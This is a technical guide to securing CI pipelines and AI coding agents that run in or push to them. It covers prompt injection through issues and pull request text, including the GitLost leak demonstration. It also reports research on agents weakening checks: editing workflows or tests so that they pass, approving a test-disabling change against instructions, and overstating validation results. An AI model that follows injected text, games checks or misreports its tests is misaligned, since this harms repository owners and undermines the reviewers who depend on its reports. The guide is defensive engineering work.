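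Limiting a secret to one pipeline isn't enough because, as Microsoft notes, pipelines belong to a repository and not to particular branches. If the maintainer allowed only the release pipeline to use the publishing token, the developer could still push a branch with an edited version of that pipeline.

A required-template check addresses this by rejecting any pipeline that doesn't extend a template the owners have approved. The template determines which parts of the pipeline a project may fill in, and the maintainer could keep it in a repository that the developer can't change. Microsoft recommends keeping scripts that use secrets in a separate, secure repository. A pipeline's author can stop calling such a script, but the check on the resource requires the pipeline to use the template.

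With the check in place, the developer can edit the pipeline and test the new runtime, but can get the token only through the approved template. As with GitHub's required workflows, the template's author still has to keep the developer's code out of the job that holds the token.

### Prow: wait for a member

Prow is the CI system that Kubernetes developers built for their own project, a program for managing software across many machines. Kubernetes' *KEP-2290* proposed that every pull request from someone outside the organisation need the label `ok-to-test` before automatic tests start. A member adds the label by commenting `/ok-to-test`.

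GitHub's default approval rule stops applying to a contributor once a maintainer has merged something of theirs. Prow's label applies to a single pull request, so an attacker who gets a spelling fix merged still needs approval for the next pull request, unless the project has made them a member. The protection is weaker within one pull request, because Prow decides whether to run the tests by checking the author's membership and then looking for the label, which isn't tied to a particular commit. The "safe to test" label on GitHub has the same weakness.

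Since January 2022, Prow administrators have also been able to name trusted GitHub Apps, whose pull requests start tests without the comment.

Kubernetes keeps most of its job definitions in a central repository, so a pull request to another repository can change the code under test but not the job. For the library, someone would first have to change the runtime in the central repository. An approved job still has access to its credentials, so a member who adds the label without reading the code may expose any secret available to the job.

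### Zuul: separate trusted and untrusted repositories

Zuul, which grew out of the OpenStack cloud software project, has the most explicit boundary of the five. According to Zuul's *Project Configuration*, an administrator assigns each repository to one of two groups. A *config-project* mainly holds CI definitions, and its jobs run with elevated privileges. An *untrusted-project* holds the software under test. It can define its own jobs, but they run in a restricted environment.

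Suppose the JavaScript library were an untrusted-project containing its own test job, and the release job and the publishing token were in a config-project. The contributor's pull request would then go through these steps:

1. Zuul reads the proposed job definition and combines it with the configuration already in use.
2. It runs the edited test job, with the new runtime, on the library as it would look after the merge.
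3. The job's playbooks (scripts for Ansible, an automation tool) run in a sandbox and can't read files outside it.
4. The result appears before anyone merges the change. The publishing token was never available to the job.

Zuul treats every pipeline (a sequence of jobs, such as the one that tests new proposals) as "pre-review" unless an administrator marks it otherwise. According to Zuul's *Secret*, a pre-review pipeline will not run a job whose playbooks would use secrets in the untrusted environment. This depends on whether somebody has reviewed the change, not on who wrote it, so a project's own developers get the same treatment as outside contributors. GitHub's `pull_request` trigger, by contrast, makes repository secrets available to pull requests from branches of the base repository before any review, so anyone with write access can get them.

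Zuul runs the merged version of a config-project's playbooks and ignores proposed edits to them, so pre-review pipelines can use that project's secrets. A trusted playbook that passed a secret to the contributor's code would still recreate the pwn request vulnerability, although Zuul's documentation describes this use of secrets as safe.

Zuul also limits each secret to the playbooks of the job that declares it, so another repository normally can't read the secret by building on that job. Owners can mark a publishing job so that it never runs before review. If a job uses an identity token instead of a stored password, the token's subject identifies the secret and the repository that defines it, so the outside service relies on Zuul's rules about who may use that secret.

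An untrusted-project can have its own secrets, but they are less well protected because any branch of the project can use them. Zuul's documentation warns owners to consider whether they trust all the branches equally. The publishing token is therefore safer in the config-project.

Jobs that need a secret from an untrusted-project have to wait for review. In one configuration on OpenDev, a hosting service that uses Zuul, a change enters a special pipeline after its first review by trusted members, and jobs there can use secrets before the merge. This allows some of the testing that the pre-review rule prevents, but it relies on the reviewers to notice any attempt to steal the secrets. According to a release note on OpenDev, older versions of Zuul may have exposed secrets through pipelines of this kind. By default, Zuul now limits each job with secrets in an untrusted-project to that project.

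Config-projects have the opposite drawback, because Zuul checks a proposed change to one for errors but doesn't use it in any test. The new configuration takes effect as soon as it merges, so a release job that is valid but wrong will fail only after the merge, and a mistake in a shared job can disrupt every project that uses it.

### Testing a change to CI itself

The table follows the contributor's runtime change through each system, with GitHub's `pull_request` trigger for comparison.

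| System | Does the edited CI file run before the merge? | Owners' credentials available | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, `pull_request` from a fork | Yes | Read-only token | Tests that need secrets can't run |
| GitLab, in the fork | Yes | None | The fork supplies machines and passwords |
| GitLab, in the original project | Yes, if a member starts it | Unprotected variables | A member must read everything first |
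| Jenkins, untrusted author | No | Those the owners' Jenkinsfile provides | The maintainer must merge or copy the edit to test it |
| Azure Pipelines, from a fork | Yes | Restricted token, no secrets | Tests that need secrets can't run |
| Prow, with central job definitions | No | Those the job provides | A member must approve, and CI edits go elsewhere |
| Zuul, untrusted-project | Yes | None that the edited job can read | Someone must maintain a separate trusted repository |

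GitHub, GitLab and Azure Pipelines all let an outsider test a change to CI without gaining privileges, and this takes almost no set-up. Of the five alternatives, only Zuul also withholds secrets from the developer in an ordinary test run, because it releases them based on review rather than write access. However, Zuul requires an administrator to keep trusted jobs in a separate repository, where nobody can fully test a change before merging it. Jobs that need the untrusted project's secrets also have to wait for a reviewer.

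## Pull requests written by AI agents

GitHub treats code pushed to the base repository as coming from an insider and code from a fork as coming from an outsider. This distinction doesn't fit coding agents well, because an agent may push to a branch of the base repository at the request of someone with write access who may not have read any of the code.

The person who delegates a task doesn't fully control the result either. A bug report from a stranger can contain instructions that the agent follows when a developer assigns it the report. This attack, called prompt injection, lets the stranger influence what the next CI run executes. GitHub lists this risk for its own agent and removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, from an issue before passing it to the agent, but the filter doesn't remove visible instructions. Under the working rule, an agent's unread code should therefore run with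 no more access than the least trusted person who could have influenced it.

### Four kinds of agent identity

An agent's access depends mainly on the account it uses. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that some agents submit pull requests as the user who started them, while others use their own recognisable accounts. The table covers runs that use the agent's version of the workflow file, so it leaves out `pull_request_target`.

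| Identity | When runs start | Secrets | Can it edit workflow files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's bot with its own rules, such as GitHub's Copilot | After someone with write access approves | Repository secrets, once approved | Yes, on its own branch |
| Installed app with write access | At once | Repository secrets | Only with the "Workflows" permission |
| Agent using the developer's credentials | At once | Whatever the developer's runs get | Yes, unless the token lacks that permission |
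| Agent working from a fork | At once, or after approval for a first-time contributor | None | Yes, but the fork restrictions still apply |

Anthropic's Claude Code can work through an installed app. According to Anthropic's setup guide, it relies on the app's permissions to read and write the repository's contents, issues and pull requests. None of these lets an app change workflow files. The app may hold other permissions, so the full list is worth reading before installation. Even without the "Workflows" permission, an app can change the test command in `package.json`, and the next test run will execute that command with any secret the test workflow passes to it.

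Only people with write access can start Claude from a comment, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* for the Claude Code action. A comment that a workflow posts with its `GITHUB_TOKEN` doesn't start Claude. The FAQ suggests posting the comment with a personal access token, which acts as a regular user, or with a separate app's token. An owner who uses the personal token to make the automation work also gives it a user's permissions.

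An agent on the developer's computer often uses the developer's login, so GitHub can't distinguish the two or apply separate rules to the agent. If the developer can push a workflow that reads a repository secret, the agent can too. Giving the agent a separate token that lacks permission to change workflow files stops it from pushing such a workflow, though it can still change the scripts that workflows call.

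The fork is the only one of the four arrangements in which GitHub withholds secrets whatever the agent edits and whoever approves the run.

### Copilot's rules

Copilot cloud agent, which GitHub used to call Copilot coding agent, works on a branch of the base repository. Only people with write access can give it tasks, and GitHub never shows it comments from people without it. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* describes a change that made the agent act on a pull request comment only if the comment mentions `@copilot`. The agent normally works on a new branch whose name starts with `copilot/`, but if someone mentions it on an existing pull request, it uses that pull request's branch. It can push only to that branch, and it can't approve or merge its pull requests.

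A colleague's pull request from such a branch would start the test workflow immediately. But according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, GitHub treats Copilot "like an outside contributor" and starts no workflows until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows".

GitHub withholds secrets from a fork's run even after a maintainer approves it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns that workflows on Copilot's pull requests, by contrast, can be privileged and have access to secrets. It tells the approver to inspect the changes first, especially those in `.github/workflows`. The maintainer should also read `package.json`, as with a fork's run.

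The default hold for forks ends once a maintainer has merged something by the same contributor, but Copilot's runs need approval each time it pushes. GitHub describes this requirement only for Copilot's own pushes. If a developer pushes a correction to Copilot's branch, the new run presumably counts as the developer's and starts at once, even if it includes Copilot commits that no one has read. GitHub handles Dependabot's branches that way.

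Since 13 March 2026, repository administrators have been able to turn the hold off. GitHub warns that this may let unreviewed code written by Copilot gain write access to the repository or reach its Actions secrets. A company can't rely on every repository following its preference, so GitHub advises enterprise owners to agree on the setting with repository administrators beforehand.

Owners can also set up "automations" that start Copilot on a schedule or in response to events, without anyone assigning a task. By default, these ignore events from people without write access, and workflows on the resulting pull requests still wait for approval. The wait prevents one automation's pull request from setting off a chain of further runs.

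### Rules in Claude Code, Cursor and Devin

Other vendors put their restrictions in different places. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a preprint, compares the documentation of Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. It records what vendors say about their products, not how people use them.

Cursor has a feature that can approve a pull request if it rates the risk below a limit set by the user. It withholds approval if one of Cursor's AI reviewers has reported a problem that needs human attention. If the pull request changes the approval policy, Cursor uses the policy from the base branch or requires human review, so an agent can't loosen the policy that applies to its own pull request. GitHub similarly reads CODEOWNERS from the base branch.

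Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. By default, it blocks the agent from disabling CI checks, approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved. The user can override a block manually. Outside that mode, Anthropic advises people in its documentation to review changes before merging but doesn't enforce this. Limits that the user states in conversation are even weaker, because Claude Code can lose them when it shortens a long conversation.

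Devin's documentation recommends human review before merging, but its interface also offers automatic merging. At deployment, Devin's hosted service requires the user to approve every release.

These rules restrict approval, merging or deployment. They don't stop GitHub from starting a workflow when the agent pushes, so an owner who installs one of these products may not get Copilot's hold on CI runs.

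### Waiting for approval or running at once

The working rule supports delaying the run until a person has read the agent's code. Someone has to read it at some point, and doing so before the run protects the secrets as well as the project. If a prompt injection has made the agent add a hostile command to `package.json`, a review after the run comes too late to protect the secrets.

The argument against waiting is that an agent can't correct a failure it doesn't know about. GitHub acknowledges that the hold delays test results. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined bug fixes that projects had closed without merging and found that 50 of the 91 by OpenAI's agent Codex (54.9%) had failed tests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found more CI failures among unmerged pull requests than merged ones and recommends that agents check their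 work against a project's CI before opening a pull request.

Both findings support giving agents test results. Neither suggests that the tests should have access to the repository's secrets.

People who have to approve runs frequently may also become careless. GitHub's *Fix with Copilot for failing Actions now in Pro, Pro+, and Max* (2026) describes a button that asks Copilot to investigate a failed job and push a fix to the developer's branch. If the hold is on and Copilot needs four attempts, somebody has to approve four runs. Farrag and Saber point out that GitHub's hold requires only a click, so a person can approve a run without reading anything.

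Approval fatigue is a reasonable worry, but how often people approve runs carelessly is unknown. In a survey by the security company ArmorCode, reported in Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*, 40% of 200 senior security and technology leaders named the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge. The survey didn't measure whether this volume makes reviewers approve runs more carelessly.

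If the worry is justified, turning off the hold makes the problem worse, because then nobody looks at the code before it runs. It is better to arrange the work so that the agent needs fewer approvals.

### Test results without credentials

The maintainer of the JavaScript library can do this by letting Copilot run the tests inside its own session, before any workflow runs on the pull request. GitHub keeps the secrets that owners give to Copilot, called Agents secrets, separate from Actions secrets, and a Copilot session can't read the latter. The set-up would be as follows:

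1. Keep the publishing token in the `npm-release` environment, which admits only `main`.
2. Create no Agents secrets. The library's tests don't need any.
3. Add the file `.github/workflows/copilot-setup-steps.yml`, which prepares the machine on which Copilot works.
4. Instruct Copilot to run `npm test` and correct any failures before it asks for a review.
5. Leave the hold on workflow runs in place. When Copilot has finished, read its changes and approve one run of the ordinary test workflow.

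The set-up file can be short:

```yaml
on: workflow_dispatch
jobs:
  copilot-setup-steps:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: npm ci
```

The `permissions` lines limit the token for these set-up steps. Copilot submits its work by pushing to its branch with a separate credential, which these lines don't affect. The maintainer should also use GitHub's own runners, as GitHub recommends, and leave on the firewall that restricts Copilot's internet access.

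Copilot can now make any number of attempts, and the maintainer approves one run at the end instead of one for every attempt. That run is still necessary because an agent's own account of its tests isn't reliable. *AgentLens* (2026) reports reviews of 32 coding-agent sessions, and 13 of the reviews found unverifiable or overstated claims about validation. In some of those sessions, the agent reported clean checks after explicit failures.

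If the tests needed a password for a private package registry, the maintainer could store a download-only password as an Agents secret. The agent's code could leak it, but a thief could use it only to download the packages.

Turning off the hold would be simpler, but in this repository it would leave the repository token exposed, because Copilot, like the developer, can raise that token's permissions by editing the test workflow. The environment would still keep the publishing token safe from Copilot's branch.

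Owners who want CI to start automatically should consider giving the agent a separate account and a fork. The fork restrictions then apply to its runs, and under the default approval setting, those runs start automatically once its first pull request has been merged. The agent can then push, read the public test results and try again without access to secrets or further approval, but this is safe only on GitHub-hosted runners.

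### How often agents change CI

*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) is the largest study of agents' CI edits. It uses an October 2025 version of AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five agents (Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code). This version covers popular repositories. Of 33,580 pull requests, 2,383 (7.1%) changed a CI configuration file.

Of the 711,923 file changes agents made, 7,817 (about 1.1%) were to CI files, and 96.77% of those were for GitHub Actions. The paper's abstract gives the CI share as 3.25%, but that figure counts every YAML file, including many unrelated to CI.

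Projects merged 67.77% of the pull requests that changed CI and 71.80% of the others. The small overall gap hides large differences between agents:

| Agent | Merged, with CI changes | Merged, without |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77.01% | 82.89% |
| Devin | 63.37% | 52.52% |
| Claude Code | 61.02% | 58.90% |
| Cursor | 60.00% | 65.74% |
| Copilot | 58.67% | 40.92% |

Ghaleb suggests that Copilot may be better at configuration than at general programming. Another explanation is that people give agents easier tasks when the work involves CI, and the study didn't compare tasks of equal difficulty.

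Ghaleb also examined 99,930 workflow runs and found almost the same success rate for pull requests that changed GitHub Actions files (75.59%) as for those that didn't (74.87%). Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code. The figures can't support that, because an agent can also raise its success rate by deleting a failing step.

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied how closely people review such changes. They used merged pull requests that people or agents had opened in June and July 2025, drawn from AIDev and a second dataset, MOSAIC-3M, which also includes pull requests by people. They focused on those that changed both application code and infrastructure, which includes CI files, container settings and deployment scripts.

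Such mixed pull requests made up 4.48% of the agents' pull requests in AIDev and 4.55% in MOSAIC-3M, compared with 3.30% of those by people. Most of them touched CI (77.12% and 71.79%). Agents usually made small changes. In MOSAIC-3M, 63.9% of the mixed pull requests altered only one infrastructure file.

Many of these changes were merged without any recorded review. Soualhi and Suleiman matched mixed pull requests with ones of similar size that changed only application code. Among the matched mixed pull requests, 43.1% of those by agents in AIDev and 56.2% in MOSAIC-3M received no comment or review from another person before the merge, compared with 19.0% of those by people. The unreviewed ones were merged in a median of about half an hour.

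A separate comparison covered 2,232 pull requests whose authors had no formal association with the project. Other people reviewed 82.7% of those written by people and 63.6% of those written by agents.

These figures call for some caution. The MOSAIC-3M comparison rests on only 80 matched pairs for agents and 79 for people. A merge without comments doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since the person who requested the change may have read it before merging. AIDev is also missing the file lists for 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests from those two months. The two studies overlap because both use AIDev, and both describe agents from 2025.

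The gap in recorded review is still large enough to justify a code owner for `.github`. Soualhi and Suleiman also recommend one, along with a ban on automatically merging pull requests that change sensitive infrastructure files.

### Evidence that agents weaken checks

Soualhi and Suleiman warn of a "circular verification failure", in which an agent edits the workflow that checks its own work, so that passing the check is no longer evidence that the work is sound. The pull request that replaced `npm test` with an `echo` command shows that this can happen. But the researchers didn't inspect the edits for weakened checks, so their data don't show how often it does.

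Better evidence of the behaviour comes from research on reward hacking, in which an agent meets the success criterion without doing the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists two relevant kinds of reward hacking in programming tasks. An agent may change CI settings, timeouts, retries or which tests run, or it may alter the tests and expected results themselves.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) summarises two benchmarks built to provoke such cheating. ImpossibleBench gives an agent tests that contradict the written specification, so passing them is a sign of cheating. EvilGenie uses hidden tests and monitors the test files to catch cheating. It detected more cheating on ambiguous tasks with faulty checks or wrong expected answers.

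That last result may be the most useful to maintainers. An agent is more likely to cheat when a test is broken, and a broken test is a common reason to ask an agent to get CI passing again.

A second agent reviewing the pull request may not catch the problem. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated team exercise in which a release owner asked Claude Opus 5.5 to approve disabling a test that was holding up a release. The model refused because this would have switched off the whole test suite. It then approved a pull request that commented out only the failing line, although its instructions forbade changes to the tests. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how common such approvals are.

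The research therefore shows that agents sometimes tamper with checks under test conditions. How often they weaken CI workflows in real repositories remains unmeasured.

### Whether agents reproduce unsafe workflows

Novee, the company behind the Cordyceps scan, claims that coding agents spread insecure workflow patterns. The claim is plausible, since language models learn partly from public code and public repositories contain many insecure workflows, but none of the research described here tests it.

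The studies by Ghaleb and by Soualhi and Suleiman recorded how often agents edited CI files and what happened to the pull requests, but they didn't scan the edited files for weaknesses. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) mentions an earlier evaluation in which language models wrote GitHub workflows from plain descriptions. The evaluation identified missing steps and misinterpreted requirements, which are not security flaws.

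Other work shows models in a more helpful role. *GHA-SmellFix* (Uchôa, 2026) presents a system that uses language models to find and repair weaknesses in workflow files. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes a pull request in which an agent gave a project's CI workflows stricter permissions. Neither paper provides much information about what agents write when nobody mentions security.

Novee's claim is still untested, but researchers could test it with existing tools. They could run the scanner zizmor on workflow files before and after each edit by an agent, as Ma and colleagues did for security fixes, and do the same for edits by people. Agents would have to add weaknesses more often than people do to make the problem worse.

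### Who is the author?

When the developer delegates a task to Copilot, GitHub records Copilot as the author of each commit and the developer as co-author. The commit message links to the session log. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the agent also signs its commits, so a reader can confirm that they came from Copilot and that nobody has altered them. The signature doesn't show whether a stranger's bug report influenced the code.

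According to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026), release notes used to credit only Copilot for these pull requests, but now name the developer who asked for the change "with" Copilot.

If a repository requires approvals for a Copilot pull request, GitHub doesn't count an approval from the developer who asked Copilot for it. Otherwise the developer could have Copilot write a change and then approve it alone, which would defeat a rule meant to involve two people. GitHub also prevents the creators of automations from approving the resulting pull requests.

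The restriction matters only if the repository requires approvals. It can also block merges in a small project. If the library's maintainer asks Copilot to edit a workflow, the only code owner is also the requester, so the maintainer would probably have to use the bypass list, as with their own pull requests.

If an agent opens a pull request as an installed app, under the app's own name, the developer who gave it the task may be able to approve the pull request despite GitHub's ban on approving one's own. Requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push doesn't prevent this, because the app pushed the code. Owners can require two approvals, at least for changes to `.github`, so that a second person must also approve.

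When an agent uses the developer's login, GitHub lists the developer as the pull request's author and doesn't let them approve it, but the record may not show that an agent wrote the code. Claude Code names itself as a co-author in its commit messages, although users can turn this off.

The developer who assigns a task to an agent usually also merges the result, so the final decision rarely belongs to an independent person. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) began with 6,819 accepted pull requests by agents and kept the 6,337 (92.9%) that the same developer had both assigned and merged. Someone else may have reviewed some of these before the merge.

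Vendors' terms generally leave responsibility with the user. According to Farrag and Saber, GitHub's terms for individuals require users to review, test and validate what its AI features produce. Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, even though Cursor sells a feature that evaluates and approves pull requests for them. An approval looks much the same in the repository's history whether a person studied the change, a person approved it without reading it, or a program judged it low-risk.

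A project that wants a person to answer for every workflow change should name a human code owner for `.github`, require that person's review, and keep agents off the bypass list. Keeping agents off the list can conflict with a product's requirements. For example, Cursor's merge queue works only if the owners let its app push to the protected branch or bypass the repository's merge restrictions.

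## AI agents that run inside workflows

A CI workflow can start an AI agent to review a pull request, sort bug reports or repair a failed build. The agent has whatever access the run gives it, and it reads the title, description, comments and code that the proposer wrote.

An agent that reviews outsiders' pull requests usually has to run with privileges, because it needs a credential for the AI service that runs its model and a token that can post its results. A fork's `pull_request` run gets neither, so the repository owner has to start the agent from a trigger such as `pull_request_target` or `issue_comment`. The default block that GitHub scheduled for 2 December 2026 therefore also stops agents that start on `pull_request_target` in public repositories, unless an event policy allows them.

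### Text that acts as an instruction

Reading a pull request is safe for the labelling run in the JavaScript library, but not for a language model. The model receives the maintainer's instructions and the contributor's text together and can't reliably distinguish them, so it may follow instructions in the contributor's text. Prompt injection can therefore make a privileged run break the working rule without executing any of the contributor's code.

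GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains the security design of the company's own product for running agents in CI. It describes how an agent with shell access could search configuration files, login keys and logs for credentials, then upload them to a website or hide them in a public comment.

The three conditions for a pwn request each have a counterpart:

| Pwn request | Prompt injection in a workflow |
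|---|---|
| The run has access that the proposer lacks | The same |
| The run fetches code that the proposer controls | The agent reads text that the proposer controls, with or without a checkout |
| Something in the run executes that code | The model follows the text and has a tool that can carry it out |

Some existing defences are useless against the attack in the second row. An agent can read a pull request's description without a checkout, so the refusal in `actions/checkout` won't stop the attack. The text may also come from a bug report or web page that the agent reads.

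The comparison is weakest in the third row. `make` runs a hostile command every time, whereas a model may refuse an instruction and then follow a reworded version of it. An owner who tries a few attacks and sees them fail therefore learns little about whether the next one will succeed.

A program in a pwn request can use anything on the machine, but a model can act only through the tools that the workflow gives it. If those tools include a shell, an attacker who controls the model can do almost as much as in a pwn request. An agent that can only return one word from a list is far less dangerous, even if the attacker chooses the word.

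No complete fix exists. Passing a title through an environment variable reliably stops the shell from treating it as a command, but there is no equivalent for models. Filters help with some tricks. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, its product turns hidden HTML comments into visible text and removes links to untrusted sites before the agent sees them. An instruction in plain English still passes through, as it does with Copilot's filter.

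### Documented cases

The prompt injection that hackerbot-claw tried at ambient-code failed. On 6 July 2026, the security company Noma Security disclosed GitLost, a researchers' demonstration in which prompt injection worked. According to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, Noma used a public issue to steer an agent that ran on GitHub's product. The agent could read other repositories, including private ones, and post a public comment.

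GitLost matters because the agent needed two permissions that an owner might reasonably grant, one to read private data and one to post publicly. It did not need a write-capable shell or a stolen password. On the product's home page, GitHub warns against letting one agent see private data, read text from untrusted sources and send information out, a combination researchers have named the "lethal trifecta".

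The trifecta describes data leaks, so it is too narrow as a general test. An agent with no access to private data can still do damage if it can merge code or approve a workflow run.

Aident blames the agent's combination of access, not prompt injection alone, and advises owners to block the attack at several independent points. The easiest step to block is the agent's reading of other repositories. GitHub says an agent needs a personal access token to do this, so an owner can prevent this kind of leak by not giving one to an agent that strangers can influence.

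### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separates reading from writing

GitHub Agentic Workflows is an open-source tool for running agents such as Copilot, Claude Code and Codex inside GitHub Actions. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub made it generally available on 28 October 2026, on the Free, Team and Enterprise plans.

An owner writes the agent's task in plain English in a Markdown file. Settings at the top of the file specify the trigger, the permissions and the changes the agent may request. A compiler turns the Markdown file into an ordinary workflow file whose name ends in `.lock.yml`, which is different from the lockfile that records action versions. GitHub loads the instructions from the Markdown file when the workflow runs, so edits to them take effect without recompiling, and the Markdown file needs a code owner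 as much as the compiled file does.

A run goes through these stages:

1. A first job checks whether the person who triggered the workflow has a suitable role in the repository.
2. A second job cleans the text of the issue, comment or pull request.
3. The agent runs in a container with read-only permissions. When it wants to post a comment, for example, it records a request in a file.
4. The workflow removes any secret values it recognises from that file and uploads it as an artifact.
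5. A separate job, also without write access, uses an AI model to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs of prompt injection.
6. If that job finds nothing, further jobs carry out the requests. Each has only the write permission that its task needs.

This design applies the split-workflow remedy to the agent instead of the contributor's code. GitHub claims that even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository, and the design supports that claim as long as the owner keeps the defaults. But the agent still decides what to request, so the last stage is safe only if its jobs treat the request as untrusted data.

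### What the agent may request

The owner lists the requests the agent may make, which GitHub calls safe outputs. According to GitHub's *Example*, the runtime rejects any other request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* says that if the owner lists none, the agent can still create a single issue.

Some of the available outputs are much more powerful than others:

| Output | Default limit per run | What a hijacked agent could do |
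|---|---|---|
| `add-labels` | 5 calls | Apply misleading labels |
| `add-comment` | 1 | Publish what it has read |
| `create-pull-request` | 1 | Propose hostile code |
| `push-to-pull-request-branch` | 1 | Add hostile code to a pull request |
| `approve-workflow-run` | 1 | Start a run that was waiting for a person |
| `merge-pull-request` (experimental) | 1 | Merge a change that meets the policy conditions |

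A limit of one offers little protection for the last two. An agent that reads text from strangers should not have `approve-workflow-run`, because a stranger could try to use that text to get it to approve a run on their own pull request. Approving a fork's run would do little harm, but approved runs on Copilot's pull requests can have access to secrets.

Rejecting unlisted requests blocks writes the owner didn't allow, but it doesn't prevent leaks. In GitLost, a public comment was enough to cause one. GitHub's *Example* is therefore only partly right that rejecting unlisted requests makes it safe to let an agent read text from less trusted authors.

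### Edits to workflow files

By default, the tool refuses an agent's edits to workflow files. As of May 2026, GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists everything in `.github/` as protected and gives "blocked" as the default policy, which makes the request fail with an error. Owners can instead allow such edits or have the tool open an issue for a person to review them. Setting the policy explicitly is sensible in case the default changes.

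To allow edits to workflow files, the owner must also connect a GitHub App and set `allow-workflows: true`, because the `GITHUB_TOKEN` can never change those files.

The protection also covers `package.json`, so an agent can't redefine the `test` script in the JavaScript library. It covers `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` too, which hold standing instructions for agents. If an agent could edit those two files, one successful prompt injection could plant instructions for later runs.

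The list doesn't name Makefiles, `.npmrc` or test files, and a malicious edit to any of them can change what CI runs or what counts as success. An owner can block these edits with `allowed-files`, which rejects every change outside the named paths. An agent that only maintains documentation, for instance, could be limited to `docs/**`. The tool also opens pull requests as drafts by default, and the agent can't override this.

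These limits do not apply to an agent with direct write permissions or to custom jobs that the owner adds. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections therefore depend on how each workflow is configured. Even when a repository uses the product, a reviewer has to read the compiled file to see which protections apply.

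### Who can start the agent, and whose text it reads

Agentic workflows that start on `pull_request` ignore forks unless the owner lists the forks to accept, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. Together with the role check, this keeps most strangers from starting an agent.

Restricting who can trigger an agent doesn't keep outside contributors' text away from it. A maintainer may ask the agent to review a contributor's pull request, and the agent then reads the contributor's words on the maintainer's authority. Checks on who commented "run the tests" fail for the same reason.

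GitHub's second control filters text by its author. When the agent requests an issue, comment or pull request, a gateway removes any content whose author is below a chosen trust level. In public repositories, the default level allows only content from owners, members and collaborators. GitHub describes the filter as acting on content the agent requests, so it may not cover text from the triggering event that an owner inserts in the agent's instructions.

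This filter works well for an agent that writes weekly reports for the team, but not for one that sorts strangers' bug reports, because it would remove the bug reports the agent needs to read. GitHub tells owners of such sorting workflows to set the level to `none`, which turns the filter off where prompt injection is most likely. These agents therefore have to be safe even when they follow a stranger's instructions.

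### Secrets and network access

An agent can't leak a secret it never receives, so GitHub's tool keeps the key for the AI service in a separate container. That container adds the key when it forwards the agent's requests to the model. Another container holds the credentials for other tools. Owners can still deliberately pass a secret to the agent, and GitHub tells them to review those paths carefully.

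A hijacked agent can use the AI service without seeing the key. GitHub warns that the forwarding container doesn't check which program in the agent's container sent a request, so the attacker could run up a bill. In June 2026, GitHub gave the default cap as 1,000 credits ($10) per run.

A firewall restricts the agent to a list of internet domains. This blocks the simplest theft, in which the agent sends a password to the attacker's server. It can't block a leak through an approved output, as in GitLost, where the information would appear in a GitHub comment. Redacting secrets from the agent's output doesn't prevent this either, because redaction searches for the exact text of known secrets, which don't include private source code.

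### A second model and a human reviewer

The AI check in stage five might recognise private code in a public comment. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it compares the agent's output with the workflow's purpose, and the workflow writes nothing if the check itself breaks down. By default, the check uses the same AI engine as the agent and reads output that the attacker may have shaped, so text that fools the agent may also fool the check. The page gives no detection rate, and owners can turn the check off. They can also add conventional scanners, which don't take instructions from what they scan.

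A person can approve the output instead. The owner adds a job before the ones that write and gives it an environment with required reviewers, so GitHub holds the run until a reviewer approves it. The agent can't influence this rule, which is set in the repository's settings. The reviewer may still approve a harmful request by mistake, but checking the agent's request is easier than deciding whether to approve a CI run, since the request is usually a short comment or a small change.

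GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* argues that manual approval creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation. That is right for labels, but the delay is worth it for a merge or a comment from an agent that can read private code. An owner who finds the approvals too frequent should first ask whether the agent needs such a powerful output.

### A labelling agent

Suppose the maintainer of the JavaScript library wants labels based on what a change does, which file names alone can't show. The maintainer could use GitHub's tool with `add-labels` as the only output, but would still have to restrict which labels the agent can choose. One way to do that is with an ordinary workflow that has two jobs.

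The first job has a read-only token. A script gives the model the pull request's title, description and changes as text, and the model returns one word. It has no shell and no web access. The second job never sees the pull request's text:

```yaml
label:
  needs: agent
  runs-on: ubuntu-latest
  permissions:
    pull-requests: write
  steps:
    - env:
        CHOICE: ${{ needs.agent.outputs.label }}
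        NUMBER: ${{ github.event.pull_request.number }}
        GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
      run: |
        case "$CHOICE" in
          bug|documentation|dependencies) ;;
          *) exit 1 ;;
        esac
        gh api "repos/$GITHUB_REPOSITORY/issues/$NUMBER/labels" -f "labels[]=$CHOICE"
```

The `case` lines stop the job unless the model's answer is one of the three labels. The answer arrives in an environment variable, so it can't inject a command. The pull request number comes from GitHub's event, not the model, so the contributor can't redirect the label to someone else's pull request. To accept pull requests from forks, the workflow has to start on `pull_request_target`, and the maintainer has to allow that trigger for this one file.

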